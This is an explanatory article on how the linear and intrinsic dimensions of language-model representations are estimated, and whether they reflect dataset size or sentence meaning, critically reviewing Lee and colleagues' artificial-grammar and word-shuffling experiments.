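# Whether representation geometry in language models reflects dataset size or sequence meaning

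## How the dimension of a model's representations is measured

At each of its layers, a language model computes a vector, or long list of numbers, for each word or word fragment it processes. Researchers call this vector a representation. Several thousand texts yield several thousand vectors, which can be treated as points in space. Representation geometry is the study of the shape of the cloud these points form. One of the properties researchers measure most often is the cloud's dimension, which is roughly the number of directions in which it extends or varies.

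*Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (Lee, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measures dimension in two ways and proposes that each reflects a different property of text. On this account, linear dimension, the number of straight directions needed to contain the cloud of representations, reflects form, or how much distinct text the dataset contains. Nonlinear intrinsic dimension (ID), the number of independent directions in which the cloud varies locally, reflects the meaning of whole sequences. The paper's central observation is that shuffling the words within each sentence raises linear dimension and lowers ID. Other researchers attribute the same measurements to how experimenters assemble their texts, faults in the estimators, grammatical complexity, or statistics of the model's training text.

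The dispute matters in practice because researchers already use ID to detect machine-written text and to tell true answers from hallucinated ones. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) list examples of both uses in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*.

Every such experiment involves two bodies of text. The training corpus is the text from which the model learned its weights. The probe dataset is the text that an experimenter later feeds to the trained model to measure its representations.

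### From a text to a point

A model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector of D numbers. D, the ambient dimension, is fixed for a given model. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and a feed-forward step transforms each position separately. The layer adds both results to the running vector, known as the residual stream. A text of 16 tokens in a model with 32 layers therefore produces 512 vectors, one per token at each layer.

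Most studies represent each text as one point per layer by keeping only the vector at the last token. *Bridging Information-Theoretic and Geometric Compression in Language Models* (Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni, 2023) gives the fullest reasons for this choice. Texts differ in length, so they have to be reduced to vectors of equal size. In these models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last one has access to the whole text. In "The calm French teacher feeds the cat", for example, the vector at "French" is the same whatever comes after it. The model also predicts the next token from the last position, so the information relevant to that prediction should collect there.

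Averaging over all positions is the obvious alternative, but Cheng and colleagues left it to later work. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) compares representations of text with representations of corresponding images, and reports that an average over the tokens a model generates captures more of the meaning than any single token does. This result does not carry over directly, because probe datasets consist of text the model reads rather than text it generates, but it does suggest that the last-token rule is a convention with drawbacks. One drawback is that the last vector depends heavily on the final word, and Osman and colleagues show that the variety of final words can by itself shift an ID estimate.

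With one D-dimensional vector per text, a probe dataset of N texts gives N points in a D-dimensional space at each layer. For OPT-6.7b, one of the models Cheng and colleagues used, D is 4,096. Lee and colleagues generated 50,000 sentences for each experimental condition and split them into five sets of 10,000 to check how stable their estimates were across sets. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) did the same with 50,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*. Repeating the estimate at every layer gives a profile of dimension against depth.

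### Linear dimension

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to measure linear dimension, d. It centres the cloud of points on its mean and finds the direction of greatest variance. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found, until it has D directions. Each direction has an eigenvalue λ, the variance along it, and d is the smallest number of directions whose eigenvalues add up to a chosen share of the total. Lee and colleagues set the share at 99%. *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (Jazayeri and Ostojic, 2021) gives 80% as a common threshold in neuroscience, where much of this toolkit comes from.

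The participation ratio (PR) needs no threshold:

PR = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

If a cloud has equal variance in 50 directions and none elsewhere, its PR is 50. Unequal variances lower the PR. For example, a cloud with one direction of variance 50 and a hundred directions of variance 0.5 each has a total variance of 100. Reaching 99% of that total takes the large direction and 98 of the small ones, so d = 99. The participation ratio is 100² / (2,500 + 25), or about 4. PR is close to a count of the dominant directions, while d at a 99% cutoff also counts many weak ones.

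Lee and colleagues computed both the PCA dimension and the participation ratio, but set the participation ratio aside. It was lower than their estimates of ID, which a linear dimension should not be, and the number of directions it implied covered only 60 to 80% of the variance. This is a fair reason, but it means their claims about linear dimension are claims about PCA at one particular cutoff.

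That cutoff can also give a misleadingly low dimension. Some models have a few coordinates, called rogue dimensions, with values far larger than the rest. Because variance scales with the square of the values, these coordinates can account for nearly all of it. In Pythia-160m, a small openly released model, Lee and colleagues found that fewer than 50 directions accounted for 99% of the variance in the intermediate layers when the input was shuffled text. Raising the cutoff to 99.9% weakened the effect, but they kept 99% to allow comparison with other models.

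### Intrinsic dimension and the TwoNN estimator

A rolled-up sheet of paper needs three straight directions to hold it, yet two numbers are enough to specify any position on it. ID is meant to capture the two. A formal version, which Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use under the name of pointwise dimension, starts from the share P(r) of the data that lies within distance r of a given point:

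ID = the limit of log P(r) / log r as r shrinks to 0

Intrinsic dimension (ID) measures how quickly the number of points in a neighbourhood grows with its radius. Doubling the radius doubles the number of points on a line and quadruples it on a sheet. In general, it multiplies the number by 2 to the power ID.

A finite set of points has no such limit, because below some radius every ball contains only its own centre. Lee and colleagues concede this. A probe dataset gives a discrete set of vectors, so an estimator calculates what the dimension would be if these points had come from a manifold (a continuous shape that looks flat up close).

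The estimator they rely on is TwoNN, short for two nearest neighbours. Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, derived it as follows. Take one point and let r₁ and r₂ be the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose that in this small region the points scatter at random with constant density ρ. In a space of dimension ID, a ball of radius r has volume ω·r^ID, where ω is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball that reaches out to the first neighbour and the shell between the first and second neighbours then have volumes

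v₁ = ω·r₁^ID  and  v₂ = ω·(r₂^ID − r₁^ID)

For randomly scattered points these two volumes behave like the gaps between successive random arrivals: they are independent, and both follow an exponential distribution with rate ρ. The ratio of two such quantities, R = v₂/v₁, has a distribution free of ρ, namely P(R ≤ x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x). The factor ω cancels as well. Writing μ for the ratio of distances r₂/r₁, we have R = μ^ID − 1, and substituting this for x gives

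F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−ID)

F(μ) is the share of points whose ratio is at most μ. It does not depend on the density of the points, so crowded and sparse regions can contribute to the same estimate.

A shorter derivation gives the same result. Given that the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the first is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. The probability that it lies within r₂/μ of the point is the ratio of the smaller ball's volume to the larger ball's, which is μ^(−ID).

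In high dimensions most of a ball's volume lies near its surface, so the two neighbours tend to be almost equally far away and μ is close to 1. The median μ is 2^(1/ID), which is 2 for a line, 1.41 for a sheet, 1.07 when ID is 10 and 1.01 when ID is 50. Estimating a large ID therefore requires distinguishing values of μ that differ in the second or third decimal place.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into −ln(1 − F(μ)) = ID · ln μ, a straight line through the origin with slope ID. Facco and colleagues sort the observed ratios, use each one's rank divided by N as its value of F, and fit the line. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, give a maximum-likelihood version that fits on one line:

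ID = (N − 1) / Σ ln μᵢ

Five invented points show the arithmetic.

| Point | r₁ | r₂ | μ = r₂/r₁ | ln μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.10 | 0.095 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 0.182 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.30 | 0.262 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 0.405 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 2.00 | 0.693 |

The logarithms sum to 1.64, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is 4/1.64, or about 2.4. For the line fit, the values of F are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The last point must be dropped because ln(1 − F) is infinite there, and the other four give a slope of about 3.7. Both are valid versions of the same estimator, and their results differ this much because five points are far too few. If the ratios are independent, the variance formula in Denti and colleagues gives the maximum-likelihood estimate a standard deviation of ID/√(N − 2), which is 58% of the true value for five points and 1% for 10,000.

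Facco and colleagues tested the line fit on 2,500 points from shapes of known dimension. The estimate was 14.09 for a 14-dimensional cube and 2.01 for a Swiss roll, a two-dimensional sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. For a 20-dimensional cloud with very distant outliers, it was only 6.05, because a few very large ratios lowered the fitted slope. Discarding the largest 10% of ratios raised that estimate to 22.16 and left the Swiss roll's at 2.01. They adopted this trimming as standard.

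### Larger neighbourhoods

TwoNN assumes constant density only out to each point's second-nearest neighbour, which is the weakest such assumption possible for this kind of method. But it depends entirely on the smallest distances in the data, which noise corrupts most. Other estimators use a larger number of nearest neighbours, k.

The maximum-likelihood estimator (MLE) is older than TwoNN. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, also model the points near x as a random scatter of constant density, and compare the distance r_k to the k-th neighbour with the distance to every nearer one:

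ID(x) = [ (1/(k − 1)) · Σ ln(r_k / r_j) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1

They then averaged the estimates over all points and over k from 10 to 20. When k = 2, the sum has one term and the estimate at each point is 1/ln μ. Schulte and Rügamer note that TwoNN is therefore a special case of the MLE.

The dimension estimate depends on how one averages. The five values of 1/ln μ in the table have a mean of 4.7, but averaging the logarithms first and then inverting gives 3.1. MacKay and Ghahramani pointed out, in a comment on Levina and Bickel, that the second procedure is the one consistent with the theory, and researchers who study neural networks now usually use it.

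GRIDE, the generalized ratios estimator of Denti and colleagues, keeps the economy of TwoNN and moves the two neighbours outward. *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) describes the aim as choosing neighbours far enough away to escape the noise. The usual choice is the neighbour of rank k/2 and the neighbour of rank k. If μ now stands for the ratio of those two distances, its probability density is

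f(μ) = ID · (μ^ID − 1)^(k/2 − 1) / [ B(k/2, k/2) · μ^((k − 1)·ID + 1) ]

where B is the Beta function, a normalising constant. Setting k = 2 gives ID · μ^(−ID − 1), the derivative of the TwoNN formula. For larger k no closed solution exists, but the likelihood has a single peak, which a computer finds easily.

Denti and colleagues tested the benefit of using more distant neighbours on 5,000 points along a spiral in three dimensions. A single variable generates the spiral, so its true ID is 1, but they added random noise to all three coordinates. TwoNN returned 2.99 because noise dominates at the distance of the second neighbour and spreads the points in all three dimensions. GRIDE's estimate fell from 2.70 with neighbours 100 and 200 to 1.56 with neighbours 250 and 500, and to 1.00 with neighbours 750 and 1,500. Facco and colleagues had suggested widening the neighbourhoods by discarding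 most of the points, but this wastes data. With one point in a thousand left, TwoNN gave 1.7 with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 4.4.

A large k requires the density to stay roughly constant over a wider region. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) cites this as an advantage of TwoNN, which is more likely than GRIDE to meet its assumption of constant density. A common compromise, used, for example, in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026), is to compute GRIDE over a range of k and report the value at which the curve levels off.

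An ID estimate therefore always describes the data at a particular scale, which depends on N as much as on k. In Levina and Bickel's example, a hundred highly correlated points look like a line, but two thousand points from the same distribution fill out the space around it. Two studies that report "the ID" of a model's representations can thus be measuring structure at different scales in the same point cloud. All three estimators also underestimate the ID when it is high, and Schulte and Rügamer argue that they fail to track the ID of a network's representations at all.

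### One variable, a hundred directions

In work on brain recordings, Jazayeri and Ostojic separate three notions of dimension that studies often conflate. Ambient dimension is the number of coordinates, one per neuron. Embedding dimension is the number of straight directions in which the activity varies, which corresponds to linear dimension here. Intrinsic dimension is the number of continuous variables needed to locate a point on the manifold.

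Their example is a ring, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 because one angle locates any point on it. A flat ring lies in a plane and has an embedding dimension of 2, but a warped ring can extend into any number of further dimensions and still have an intrinsic dimension of 1. They cite an experiment on the cells that signal which way a mouse is facing. The activity of those cells formed a ring on which position matched the mouse's heading, and the ring was so twisted that its embedding dimension was far greater than one.

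A curve with exact numbers makes the gap plain. Let t run from 0 to 2π, and let the hundred coordinates of a point be

cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t

The value of t determines every coordinate of the point, so ID is 1. But the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so PCA finds a hundred equal eigenvalues, and d at the 99% cutoff is 99. TwoNN would recover the ID of 1 only from a dense sample. The curve is about 1,300 units long, so ten thousand random points on it are roughly 0.13 apart, close enough for a point's nearest neighbours to be the ones next to it along the curve. Twenty points would be too far apart for their distances to reveal a curve.

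For true dimensions, the order ID ≤ d ≤ D must hold. A flat space with d directions cannot contain a shape that varies independently in more than d ways, and the cloud cannot extend in more directions than there are coordinates. The order is guaranteed only when d is the dimension of a flat space that contains the entire cloud, which a variance cutoff does not ensure. For example, if a needle-shaped cloud has 99.5% of its variance along one direction and the rest spread over three others, PCA at 99% gives d = 1. With enough points, however, the neighbours of any point fill all four directions, so ID is 4. A violation of the order, such as the one Lee and colleagues found with the participation ratio, can therefore come from the summary statistic without an error in either calculation.

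Cheng and colleagues found that language model representations have intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten, in spaces of 1,024 to 4,096 coordinates. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects which variables a population of neurons encodes, and embedding dimension reflects how other circuits process and read out those variables. Their proposal does not connect linear dimension with the amount of variety in the input. Lee and colleagues added the link to dataset size, which needs its own evidence.

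### Four meanings of "dataset size"

"Dataset size" could refer to any of four quantities here, and an experiment can vary one of them while it holds the others still.

The number of texts in the probe dataset, N, limits what an estimator can resolve. Cheng and colleagues used only datasets with at least 10,000 texts, because estimates of intrinsic dimension did not settle with fewer. Lee and colleagues used the same N in every condition, so N cannot explain the differences they report between conditions.

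Then there is the number of distinct items, whether texts, words or final words. Ten thousand copies of one sentence have an N of 10,000 and contain one distinct text. Distinct words and distinct texts also come apart. Lee and colleagues built sentences from a fixed template whose open slots each take one of 50 words, and then tied adjacent slots together: with a coupling length c of 3, "strong Thai doctor" and "calm French teacher" can occur but "strong French doctor" cannot. Every word keeps its frequency as c rises, while the number of possible sentences collapses. They count twelve independent choices per sentence at c = 1 and three at c = 4. With 50 options per choice, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ possible sentences against 125,000. (The template as printed has thirteen open slots, which would multiply both figures by fifty.)

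In a figure caption, Lee and colleagues interpret linear dimension, d, "as capturing implied dataset size". They measure this idea by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given file. A very short program can output a million repetitions of "ab", whereas a program that outputs a million random letters can't be much shorter than a listing of the letters. No general procedure can compute this length, so researchers compress the file and use the compressed size as a substitute. Lee and colleagues use gzip, a common compression program that replaces repeats of recent strings with pointers to the earlier occurrences and gives frequent symbols shorter codes.

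The compressed size that an ideal compressor would achieve can be calculated for the template sentences. Choosing one of 50 words takes log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. Ten thousand sentences with twelve free choices each need about 85 kilobytes, plus a short description of the template. With three free choices they need about 21 kilobytes. Shuffling the words adds more than 40 bits per sentence, because the file must also record an arbitrary order. Shuffled text therefore has a larger implied dataset size than the coherent sentences it came from, although N and the words are identical.

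The size of a gzip-compressed file is only an upper limit on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. Gzip shortens text by exploiting repeated strings and uneven frequencies. It finds repeats only within a window of about 32 kilobytes, so it misses a sentence that recurs much later in the file. It also ignores what words mean, so it treats "cat" and "lion" as no more related than "cat" and "lawyer". This is useful for measuring surface complexity, which is the variety in the word strings regardless of their meaning.

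The last quantity is the size of the training corpus. The Pythia models were trained on the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of books, code, web pages and other text. For a given trained model, corpus size is the same for every probe dataset, so it cannot explain a difference in dimension between coherent and shuffled sentences. It can still matter indirectly, because the corpus determines which words and word orders the model encountered often in training.

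### What sequence meaning leaves out

Sequence meaning is what a text conveys through the arrangement of its words, beyond what the individual words mean. For example, "The nurse trusts the pilot" and "The pilot trusts the nurse" contain the same words but differ in sequence meaning. A measure that gives the same result for both sentences reflects, at most, the meanings of the individual words.

A sentence can be grammatical without having a clear meaning. Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but hardly anyone can say what would make it true. Predictability differs from both grammar and meaning. "The nurse trusts the ichthyologist" has the same grammar as the sentence about the pilot and is no harder to understand for someone who knows the word, but a model will assign its last word a much lower probability. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity,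 which is 2 raised to the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each token. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Cheng and colleagues found that datasets with higher perplexity tend to have higher ID, so if a study varies meaning without tracking predictability, differences in predictability could explain its results.

The same paper alters text in three ways that separate some of these properties. Shuffling the tokens within each sequence destroys the grammar but keeps the words. Replacing every token with another by one fixed rule across the dataset keeps the sentence patterns but destroys their link to real words. Replacing each token at random destroys both the patterns and the link. The fixed-rule version is the hardest to interpret, because a pattern can remain in the text yet be unrecognisable to a model that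 was never trained on those words in those roles.

Lee and colleagues rank texts by sequence meaning rather than measuring it because, they say, semantic complexity has no agreed definition. By their definition, shuffled text has less sequence meaning than coherent text, which is hard to dispute. But shuffled text such as "pilot the trusts nurse the" has also lost its grammar and most of its predictability, so a fall in ID after shuffling could come from the loss of meaning, grammar or predictability.

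## The view that linear dimension tracks surface variety and nonlinear dimension tracks meaning

Lee and colleagues attribute the fall in ID to the loss of meaning. They start from compositionality, the principle that the meaning of an expression comes from the meanings of its parts and the rules that combine them. A few rules and a finite vocabulary can produce infinitely many sentences, so text that looks highly varied may differ in comparatively few underlying ways. If a model has learned these, its representations should lie on a low-dimensional manifold, and the manifold's dimension should depend on how much composition the text involves.

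Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of composition. A dataset has more composition of form when it contains more distinct combinations of words. Composition of meaning is the way syntax combines word meanings into the meaning of a sentence. In the 2024 version of their paper, they write that "nonlinear ID encodes meaning compositionality" and that linear dimension encodes composition of form. In the abstract of the version they presented at the ACL conference in 2025, they write instead of "semantic and superficial aspects".

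"Superficial" is a better word than "formal" for what d tracks. Linguists usually count grammar as part of form, and shuffling destroys a sentence's grammar while raising d, so d cannot be tracking form in that sense. Lee and colleagues are referring to the number of different word combinations, which they call "combinatorial complexity" in the main text and "implied dataset size" in the figure caption.

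### A language with adjustable variety

Researchers cannot directly control composition in natural text, so Lee and colleagues generate sentences from a template, or small artificial grammar. In every sentence, a person does something to an animal and then something else to a second person, with two or three adjectives before each noun. Their word lists allow, for example, "The brilliant Danish plumber feeds the tiny fluffy purple otter then admires the tall reliable Thai linguist." Each verb makes sense with its object, and the adjectives follow the usual English order.

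The paper is inconsistent about the length of these sentences. The text gives 12 word categories and 16 words per sentence, which fits 12 open slots plus the fixed words "the" (three times) and "then". The printed template and the vocabulary table both have 13 slots, which makes 17 words. That is also the maximum length in a later experiment on sentence length. The difference matters slightly for coupling because 13 slots, unlike 12, leave one over when divided into groups of two, three or four, and the paper does not explain how it handles the extra slot. The calculations below use 12, which does not affect the order of the conditions.

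When the coupling length c is 1, the words in different slots are independent of one another, so almost every sentence is absent from the model's training data. Lee and colleagues could not search the Pile to confirm this, but a rough calculation makes it close to certain. At about a hundred characters per sentence, the Pile's 800 gigabytes could hold about ten billion sentences, while the grammar can produce more than 10²⁰. Even if the Pile consisted entirely of sentences from this template, it would contain fewer than one in ten billion of the possible sentences. The model must therefore derive a sentence's meaning from its words, since it cannot have memorised the whole sentence.

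Each of the four coupling lengths has a coherent and a shuffled version, giving eight conditions. According to Lee and colleagues, shuffling keeps the meanings of the words but removes the meaning of the sentence. Results vary very little between the five splits of each condition, which shows that 10,000 sentences are enough for a stable estimate. However, all five splits come from the same grammar and word lists, so another grammar might give a different result.

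The main experiments use seven Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers, unlike most, released checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. The published version adds Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, openly released models from other developers. For comparison with ordinary language, Lee and colleagues also sampled 50,000 sequences of 16 words from the Pile.

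### Results on finished models

ID is on the order of ten and d on the order of a thousand, both for the artificial sentences and for the Pile. The two measures also change differently with model size. Lee and colleagues averaged each measure over layers and fitted a straight line against D, so each slope is the increase in dimension per additional coordinate.

| Probe dataset | Slope of d | Slope of ID |
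|---|---|---|
| Coherent, c = 1 | 0.46 | 0.0023 |
| Coherent, c = 2 | 0.43 | 0.0011 |
| Coherent, c = 3 | 0.40 | 0.0009 |
| Coherent, c = 4 | 0.36 | −0.0003 |
| Shuffled, c = 1 | 0.62 | 0.0011 |
| Shuffled, c = 4 | 0.61 | 0.0009 |
| The Pile | 0.81 | 0.0017 |

On coherent sentences with c = 1, adding 1,000 coordinates to a model's representations raises their linear dimension by about 460 and their nonlinear dimension (ID) by about 2. On the Pile, the representations come close to spanning the whole space. Lee and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently capable model recovers the degrees of freedom in the data, regardless of how many coordinates it has to represent them.

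That conclusion is a little too strong. Pythia's vectors range from 128 coordinates in the smallest model to 5,120 in the largest. Over that range, a slope of 0.0011 adds about 5 to the ID and a slope of 0.0023 adds about 11, which is large for a quantity of around ten. The main text describes none of the ID slopes for the artificial sentences as statistically significant, but the appendix gives p-values of 0.013 to 0.016 for all four shuffled conditions, and the slope for the Pile is also significant. The growth of d is partly due to the limit that D places on it, since d cannot exceed D and D is only 128 in the smallest model. Still, d grows by thousands while ID grows by only a handful, and any account of the two measures has to explain this difference.

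As the coupling c falls from 4 to 1 and the number of possible sentences grows, both ID and d rise. For coherent text, this order holds at every layer, and the curves do not overlap. In fully trained models, ID is about 25 higher at c = 1 than at c = 4.

If the two conditions differ by 25, the ID at c = 1 must be above 25, more than twice the number of slots, so ID does not count the choices that went into a sentence. This is unsurprising, because the 50 animals on the list differ in many respects and a model need not arrange them along a single line. The evidence therefore lies in how the conditions rank, and the absolute values are a poor guide to how many variables the model has learned.

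The whole reading depends on the effect of shuffling the words, which lowers ID to a narrow range near the bottom of the scale and raises d. This happens in all the Pythia models, except in the layers of Pythia-160m where rogue dimensions distort d. Lee and colleagues call the fall in ID "shuffling feature collapse". They note that Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) had already observed it on text from the Pile, so it is not limited to the sentences Lee and colleagues used. The collapse is absent from the earliest checkpoints, which suggests that it depends on something the model learns.

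Lee and colleagues also tested the effect of sentence length, using versions of the c = 1 sentences with 5, 8, 11, 15 and 17 words. ID and d both rise with length and level off at around 11 words. The difference in ID between coherent and shuffled text is close to zero at five words and grows as the sentences get longer. They infer that the model's representation of a very short sentence contains little beyond the individual words, so shuffling removes little information. A longer sentence has more relations between its parts, so shuffling removes more. The results support their interpretation, although shuffling a longer sentence also disrupts more grammar.

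If ID reflects meaning, something else should reflect the variety of the word strings, and Lee and colleagues test whether linear dimension, d, does. They rank the datasets by gzip-compressed size and compare this ranking with the ranking by each measure of dimension, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other and near 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over layers, d follows compressed size closely in five of the seven Pythia models, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.96. The correlation is 0.47 in Pythia-70m and −0.50 in Pythia-160m, and Lee and colleagues attribute both results to rogue dimensions. For ID, the correlation is between −0.20 and 0.05 in all seven models, so ID does not follow compressed size closely across the full set of conditions.

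Two checks on these results are weaker than they look. Lee and colleagues repeated the ID measurements with the maximum-likelihood estimator and got nearly identical results, but this estimator shares most of TwoNN's assumptions and would share its errors. The comparison with the Pile confirms only that ID is far smaller than d and grows far more slowly with D. Coupling length can't be set in natural text, so the evidence linking dimension to the number of word combinations comes only from the artificial grammar.

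### Why prediction might produce two dimensions

The findings so far are only correlations. The reason to expect them comes from computational neuroscience. *Predictive learning as a network mechanism for extracting low-dimensional latent space representations* (Recanatesi, Farrell and colleagues, 2021) examines what networks learn about their surroundings when their only task is to predict the next observation.

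Their simplest case is a card game. A player stands on one of 25 squares in a five-by-five grid, and each square has its own random hand of five cards. Neighbouring squares have no more cards in common than distant ones, so the cards alone don't reveal the layout. At each step the player moves north, south, east or west, or stays put. The network receives the current hand and the move, and must predict the next hand. It reconstructs the grid, although it could do the task by memorising all 125 combinations of hand and move. In a plot of the main directions of variance in its hidden layer, the squares appear in their proper arrangement.

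A short derivation explains why. After training, the hidden layer's response to square s and move a is

x(s, a) = tanh(w_s + w_a + b)

where w_s is a vector for the square, w_a a vector for the move and b a constant. Let s′ be the square just north of s. The player can end up on s′ by moving north from s or by staying put on s′, and the correct prediction is the same hand either way. Suppose the network uses the same hidden representation in both cases. Then

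w_s + w_N = w_s′ + w_0

where N is the move north and 0 is staying put. Rearranging gives

w_s′ − w_s = w_N − w_0

The right-hand side does not contain s, so one step north is the same displacement wherever the player starts, and so is one step east. Twenty-five vectors with this property form a flat two-dimensional lattice, which the tanh function then bends. In the simulations, training reliably finds one shared representation for both cases, although the output layer could learn to translate two different ones into the same hand.

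*Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) finds the same tendency in an even simpler setting, a linear network that receives a position s and a shift a and must output the position s + a. Each position is coded as a vector with a single 1 in it, so all pairs of positions are equally similar. Infinitely many settings of the weights solve this task perfectly, yet training produces highly ordered representations. Because the inputs have no order, the order in the representations must come from learning to predict.

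The card game shows how prediction can produce a low-dimensional manifold, but the other half of the argument needs a richer environment. Recanatesi and colleagues let a simulated agent wander around a square arena of 64 by 64 locations with randomly coloured walls. Five sensors measure the distance and colour of the wall ahead, giving 20 numbers at each step. Three hidden variables, the agent's two position coordinates and its heading, determine all 20. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, learned to predict the next set of readings. Over training, its linear dimension rose, while its ID stayed level or fell according to five different estimators. At the end, the linear dimension was about 3.5 times the ID.

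Recanatesi and colleagues attribute the split to two demands on the network. It has to distinguish many observations, which spreads the whole cloud of points across more directions. It also has to capture how each observation leads to the next, which depends on a few hidden variables and so keeps neighbouring points on a low-dimensional surface. Linear measures depend on the whole cloud and ID depends on small neighbourhoods, so one can rise while the other falls.

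To test the explanation, they first trained 50 small networks to predict the next observation and 50 more to reproduce the current one. The predictive networks ended with the lower ID, and their main directions of variance carried more information about the agent's position. They then changed the task to predicting the positions of an elbow and a wrist, which takes only four coordinates, compared with 20 for the arena. Linear dimension again rose during training but reached a lower final value, as expected if it reflects the variety of what the network observes.

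Lee and colleagues apply this idea to text, where the observations are word strings and the hidden variables are the semantic features that help predict the next word. On this view, shuffling raises the linear dimension d because it makes the strings more varied, and lowers the nonlinear dimension ID because it removes the sequence meaning that those features would capture.

Having a high linear dimension and a low nonlinear dimension may also be useful to a model. When representations extend in many straight directions, a simple readout can easily separate categories with a flat boundary. High-dimensional representations can lead a system to overfit, or learn accidents of its training data, but the risk is smaller if the points lie on a manifold of low ID. Lee and colleagues cite similar patterns in other research. Manley and colleagues (2024) found that the linear dimension of activity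 in the mouse cortex grows with the number of neurons recorded, much as d grows with D. De and Chaudhuri (2023) found that nonlinear dimension captures the content of a network's task better than linear dimension does.

However, the theory does not carry over fully from the arena to text, partly because the result depends on the linear measure. Recanatesi and colleagues used the participation ratio, which was well above the ID in their network. In Pythia it was below the ID, so Lee and colleagues set it aside. The language-model results therefore agree with the theory only when linear dimension is measured with the 99% PCA cutoff.

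A deeper difficulty is that Recanatesi and colleagues change what the network has learned and keep the observations the same, while Lee and colleagues change the text and keep the network the same. The first experiment therefore does not settle what should happen in the second. In the arena, a network that failed to extract the hidden variables had a higher ID than one that succeeded, which Recanatesi and colleagues attributed to a less smooth manifold. We might expect a language model that cannot make sense of shuffled text to have a higher ID too. To explain why Lee and colleagues observe a lower ID instead, we need the extra assumption, which may well be true, that a trained model represents fewer features, and does so smoothly, when the text lacks the structure it knows.

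The arena's hidden variables, position and heading, are not meanings either. They are few, continuous and known to the experimenter. Recanatesi and colleagues speculate that low-dimensional representations also encode semantic relations, and they name text as a subject for later work. Their experiments support the general idea that prediction can expand a cloud of representations while simplifying its local shape. Extending that idea to sequence meaning depends on the experiments with the artificial grammar.

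### Counting the sentences

How strongly those experiments support this view depends on which properties of the text change together. With a coupling length of c, each sentence has 12/c independent choices. Each choice multiplies the number of possible sentences by 50 and adds about 5.6 bits to each sentence.

| c | Independent choices | Possible sentences | Bits per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 50¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 67.7 |
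| 2 | 6 | 50⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 33.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 50⁴ = 6,250,000 | 22.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 50³ = 125,000 | 16.9 |

Implied dataset size is different from the number of distinct sentences in a sample. If the sentences are independent draws, a split of 10,000 contains about 9,600 different sentences at c = 4, about 9,990 at c = 3, and almost certainly no repeats at c = 2 or c = 1. The number of distinct sentences is thus nearly constant, and from c = 3 to c = 1 it changes by only about one in a thousand, yet d and ID both rise at every step. The two measures therefore cannot be responding to the number of different sentences in the sample. The size of the pool that the sentences come from does change, or equivalently, how often pieces of them recur. At c = 4 each four-word combination appears about 200 times in a split, and gzip can compress those repeats.

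As the number of possible strings shrinks, so does the number of possible meanings. At c = 1, the brilliant plumber can be Danish or Greek, and can feed the otter or photograph it. At c = 4, "brilliant", "Danish", "plumber" and "feeds" always occur together, so a single choice determines who acts and what they do. Each independent choice in a coherent dataset changes both the wording and the meaning, so both can vary in 12 ways if there are 12 choices, but in only three ways if there are three. Lee and colleagues acknowledge and use the fact that, within coherent text, semantic complexity must rise and fall with the complexity of form.

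The coupling experiment therefore cannot distinguish the two interpretations, because it changes meaning and surface variety at once. ID should rise as c falls, as it does, whether it tracks meaning or surface variety. The same argument applies to d, and testing more models or sentences would not help. Among the four coherent datasets, both ID and d follow the order of implied dataset size, so the finding that only d correlates with compressed size also depends on the shuffled datasets.

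| Change to the text | Surface variety | Sequence meaning | d | ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower c, coherent text | rises | rises | rises | rises |
| Lower c, shuffled text | rises | absent throughout | rises | rises slightly |
| Shuffling, same c | rises | falls | rises | falls |

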